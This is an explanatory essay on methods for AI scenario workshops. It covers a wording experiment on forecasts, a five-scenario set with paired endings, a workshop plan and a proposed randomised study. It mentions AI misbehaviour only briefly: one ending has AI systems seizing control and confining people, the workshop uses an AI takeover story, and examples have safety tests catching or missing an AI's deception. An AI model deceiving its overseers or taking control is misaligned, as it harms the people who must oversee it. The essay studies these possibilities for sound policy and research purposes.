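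Asking for "plausible" outcomes is supposed to free people from thinking only about likely ones. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*. In September 2021, they recruited 264 English-speaking graduates through the paid research site Prolific. Each participant studied diagrams about Covid deaths in England and house prices in the UK, one simple and one more detailed. Participants saw the latest figures and, depending on their group, gave "surprising", "plausible" or "probable" high and low values for a date six or 12 months later.

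| Average gap between high and low values | House prices, simple diagram | House prices, detailed diagram | Monthly deaths, simple diagram | Monthly deaths, detailed diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Surprising" | £174,251 | £212,619 | 39,935 | 10,120 |
| "Plausible" | £100,123 | £82,857 | 4,032 | 10,739 |
| "Probable" | £66,413 | £85,378 | 5,123 | 5,172 |

The word "surprising" roughly doubled the gap for house prices. "Plausible" and "probable" drew similar answers. They differed significantly only for house prices, and that result depended on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in just the predicted direction. Adding more causes to a diagram had no clear effect.

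The result for deaths is less reliable. People who saw the detailed diagram gave about the same range for "surprising" as for "plausible". The difference came from people who saw the simple diagram, and their answers varied so much that a few very large figures could explain it.

Asking people for surprising values partly means asking them for bigger ones, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone came to believe extremes were more likely. A wider range doesn't show better judgement either, since a range from zero to infinity would always contain the right answer.

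Organisers who ask for "plausible" AI futures will probably get scenarios close to what participants already expect. They could ask instead for "an outcome that would surprise you but that you can't rule out". This change of wording has been tested, but only on individuals working online for about 20 minutes. Organisers should leave the word "surprising" out of any question about probability, because it would confuse people.

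Even writers who want to shock can be too cautious. In *Europe 2031*, Europeans lose access to the best American models in 2029. *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that two days after the scenario was published, the US government demanded that Anthropic block foreigners from its latest model.

### Five futures with two endings each

*Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, used a more systematic approach. The Centre's team listed 25 factors that could shape AI's development and kept nine, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. Treating each as a yes-or-no question gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The Centre says the team discarded combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories and revised them with feedback from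 20 experts. The result was five scenarios, each with two endings.

| Scenario | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau: progress stalls | Investors retreat, but useful tools spread | Hackers remove an open model's safeguards, and cyberattacks multiply |
| Big AI: a few companies dominate | AI workers drive economic growth | Companies become too powerful for governments to challenge |
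| Arms Race: the US and China compete | War, with strikes on data centres | A nuclear standoff, then a monitored truce |
| Diplomacy: an AI incident brings countries together | Stable rules and shared gains | A pause that secret projects undermine |
| Take-off: AI improves itself | Abundance, and time to decide what to do with it | AI systems seize control and confine people to safe zones |

Pairing the endings stops readers from assuming that slow progress is safe and fast progress is fatal. Each scenario in the web edition, *The future of AI*, also states its assumptions at the start, so a reader who doubts that AI will run out of good training data can challenge that assumption directly.

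The two endings of Plateau are less helpful for working out which decisions matter, because they differ in whether a huge training run succeeds or disappoints, and a minister can't choose that result. Policymakers would learn more from two endings that start from the same technical facts and differ in one decision.

The set of scenarios also shouldn't be treated as a representative sample of possible futures. The team left out worlds where powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more for policy. It also chose not to give probabilities. The number of bad endings therefore reflects which scenarios the team selected, and readers can't conclude from it that AI will probably go badly. Organisers should explain this before participants start counting endings. This recommendation is inferred from how people's estimates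 inflate when they consider scenarios one by one.

In 2026, the Centre for Future Generations used five scenarios to test more than 40 policies for Europe. Evaluators scored each policy, and *AI Preparedness* recommends the 20 that did well in all five scenarios, such as hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay. It also flags policies that at least three evaluators thought carried serious risks in a particular scenario. This is a sensible way to find policies that Europe is unlikely to regret, but it can reject a policy that does nothing in four scenarios and prevents a disaster in the fifth. Adding a second list of policies that are worth having for a single scenario would fix this.

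### One story or several?

Juijn worked on both the five-scenario set and *Europe 2031*, so the two projects make a good comparison.

A set of scenarios takes more work to build and maintain than a single story. The original five took eight months. A later grant of about €25,600 mostly paid for 85% of one analyst's salary from January to April 2026, while the team updated the scenarios, tested policies and briefed officials (Centre for Future Generations' *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*). *Europe 2031*, a single story, was mostly produced in its writers' free time, with limited funding for things like a website and translation. Its budget therefore understates the work involved, and nobody has published the hours that either project took.

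The single story seems to have been easier to talk about. Schaefer reports that it went viral and was widely discussed in Brussels technology circles within two weeks. It has two main characters and one plot, while readers of the whole set have to keep track of ten endings. But this attention doesn't show that readers remember the story accurately, and no study seems to have tested what readers of either one recall.

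A single story is more likely than several to fix readers on one future. *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry* objects that the original story's case for building data centres rests on unstated assumptions. Other critics told Schaefer that it neglected AI safety and Europe's successes. A rival scenario might have exposed these gaps. However, experiments with multiple scenarios have had mixed results, so adding scenarios doesn't reliably solve the problem.

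For a short workshop, one story followed by one contrasting scenario is a reasonable compromise. This recommendation is an inference, since nobody has compared exercises that use one, two and five AI scenarios.

### A three-hour workshop

The plan below is for a group that wants to estimate a risk and then decide what to do about it. A choice is "tested" if someone has compared it with an alternative, "inferred" if the evidence comes from other tasks or subjects, and "untested" if there is no direct evidence. The sequence as a whole is untested.

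| Minutes | Activity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | Explain the session. Everyone privately writes down an estimate, their confidence, and how afraid, worried and hopeful they feel | Inferred |
| 15–40 | Everyone reads the same AI takeover story alone | Untested |
| 40–45 | Second estimate, given at once, and the same ratings of feelings | Inferred from the two-response method |
| 45–75 | Split the story into steps and give each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Add other routes to the same outcome | Inferred |
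| 75–110 | Take a break, then read a contrasting scenario | Inferred, from conflicting results |
| 110–145 | Hear the strongest objection to the takeover story, then the best reply | Objections tested in a small informal poll; replies untested |
| 145–155 | Final private estimate, feelings and main reason | Inferred |
| 155–175 | Choose actions that people in the room could take | Inferred from health messages |
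| 175–180 | Debrief | Untested |
| Four to six weeks later | Repeat the questions and ask what people have done | Inferred |

Participants should give their estimates by answering one question with a clear outcome and date, such as "What is the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment by 2100?" They should type a number into the same empty box every time. In informal testing by AI Impacts, estimates differed when people were offered sliders or buttons. If the format changed partway through the exercise, a facilitator could mistake its effect for the effect of the story.

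Participants should keep their answers private until the end, so that they don't copy the most senior person's number. For the contrasting scenario, the facilitator could keep the takeover story's opening and change one event, for example by having a safety test catch the AI's deception. People can then argue about that event instead of choosing the story they like better. The person presenting the objection should believe it, or at least ask someone who does to check it.

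The last half hour matters because people may avoid a frightening subject if they see no effective response. *Strategy Workshop Summary* (Cussins, 2019) reports that participants in a 2019 role-play about AI complained of having too few tools, even in seemingly powerful positions. One remedy is backcasting, in which people start from an outcome they want and work back to the actions that would lead there. Kyosovska and Crichton-Miller (2026) describe a workshop where 21 experts and stakeholders did this for AI and European jobs in 2045. In a three-hour session, each action should have a named person and a first step for the following week, both of which are missing from an action like "support international cooperation".

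### What 10%, 35% and 20% would mean

Suppose a participant estimates 10% at the start, 35% straight after the story and 20% at the end. The facilitator knows that the stated estimate rose by 25 points, then fell by 15, ending at twice its starting level.

The first jump, from 10% to 35%, raised the odds almost fivefold, from 1:9 to about 4.8:9. An invented story is hardly strong enough evidence to justify that increase, though it could have drawn attention to a real danger the participant had overlooked.

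The drop from 35% to 20% may not be a move from an emotional answer to a reasoned one. The participant had 25 minutes to think while reading, so the 35% may already reflect some deliberation. The drop could be due to the step-by-step calculation, the second scenario, the objection, fading fear or a wish to seem moderate. The participant might also have roughly split the difference between 10% and 35%, since the midpoint is 22.5%.

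Participants' ratings of their feelings are slightly helpful for explaining why their estimates changed. If fear rose and fell with the estimate, fear may have caused the change, but a higher estimate could also have caused the fear. Written reasons may be more useful because the facilitator can check a claim such as "I hadn't realised the company could keep the model secret", although people often invent reasons afterwards.

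From the step-by-step answers, a facilitator can firmly conclude only whether a participant's estimates are consistent with each other. If the probabilities of the steps in the story multiply to 12% and the participant gives other routes a further 8%, a final answer of 20% is consistent. If the steps alone multiply to 30%, 20% is inconsistent because the total risk can't be lower than the risk from one route. The facilitator can point this out without knowing the true risk.

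None of this shows which of the three estimates is closest to the truth. If the participant still says 20% a month later, either the change has lasted or they have remembered the number. Asking them for the best objection as well would help to tell whether they remember the argument.

### A randomised evaluation

The workshop can't show whether a story affects people differently from an argument, because everyone gets both the story and the discussion. A separate online experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to read either a story or an argument making the same claims, and to answer questions either immediately or after ten minutes. In addition to these four groups, a fifth would read something unrelated.

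Preparing the texts would take the most work. Researchers could list eight claims, such as "safety tests may miss deception", and write a story and an argument of equal length that each contain all eight. Before the experiment, other readers would list the claims they found in each text. If they found seven of the claims in the argument but only four in the story, the researchers would need to rewrite the story.

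Each group would answer four sets of questions:

- **Feelings.** Ratings of fear, worry, hope and how close the risk feels, at the same time as the estimate.
- **Estimate.** One number, in the same format for everyone.
- **Recall of reasons.** Which claims they remember, and the best objection they can think of. People who don't know which text each participant read would score the answers.
- **Later action.** A month on, whether they spend a small bonus or half an hour of their time on the subject. The options should include sources that dispute the risk, so that the study doesn't count agreement as thoughtfulness.

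Suppose the story's readers average 30% when they answer immediately and 23% after the delay, while the argument's readers average 22% and 21%. The gap between the two groups shrinks from eight points to two, so most of the story's extra effect appears only when people answer immediately. People can both think and calm down during the ten-minute delay. Researchers could separate the effects of thinking and calming down by asking half of the delayed group to think about the text and giving the other half puzzles to solve.

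The experiment would need about 780 people across the four groups to detect an average difference of 0.2 standard deviations between story and argument, using the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting whether that difference changes by 0.2 standard deviations after a delay would take about 3,100. The total would be higher after adding the puzzle group and the unrelated text and allowing for people who don't return after a month. At the £3 that Derbyshire and colleagues paid each participant, 3,100 people would cost about £9,300 before fees and the follow-up, much less than the grant for updating the five scenarios.

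Testing a full workshop this way would be far harder. Derbyshire and colleagues estimate that a proper trial would need several hundred motivated, knowledgeable people working in equivalent teams for several days. They recommend testing one part at a time, although this misses whatever people learn from each other.

### Frightening people on purpose

Derbyshire and colleagues got approval from a university ethics committee, gave participants an information sheet and a consent form, and debriefed them afterwards. They asked about deaths and house prices and were not trying to scare anyone. A study that uses an extinction story to provoke fear needs at least as much care, and so does a workshop, even though organisers outside universities may not need approval.

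There is a case for using upsetting scenarios in exercises, since adults can already read *AI 2027* at home with no warning or support, and many would want to know about a serious danger even if it upset them. However, participants may find it harder to stop than someone reading at home. An official sent by their department may not feel able to walk out in front of colleagues, and a paid participant may fear losing the money. Organisers should tell people beforehand that the story describes human extinction, offer an equally respectable alternative task, and pay those who leave early. These protections are untested in AI exercises. A warning could also put off the most anxious people, so an evaluation should give every group the same warning and report how many people dropped out.

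How much fear is justified depends on the purpose of the exercise. In a crisis rehearsal, people are practising for some stress. In a workshop meant to produce an estimate, fear can cause errors, so organisers should use the mildest story that still makes the events clear. If organisers aim to persuade, they should say so. *Europe 2031* states that aim and invites criticism of its details.

In the debrief, researchers should tell participants which parts of the story are invented, how much estimates vary among informed people, and where to get help. The debrief may weaken the effect that researchers hoped to measure a month later. They should still debrief everyone on the day of the exercise and accept that the follow-up will measure the combined effect of the story and the debrief, because cleaner data would not justify leaving people frightened for a month.
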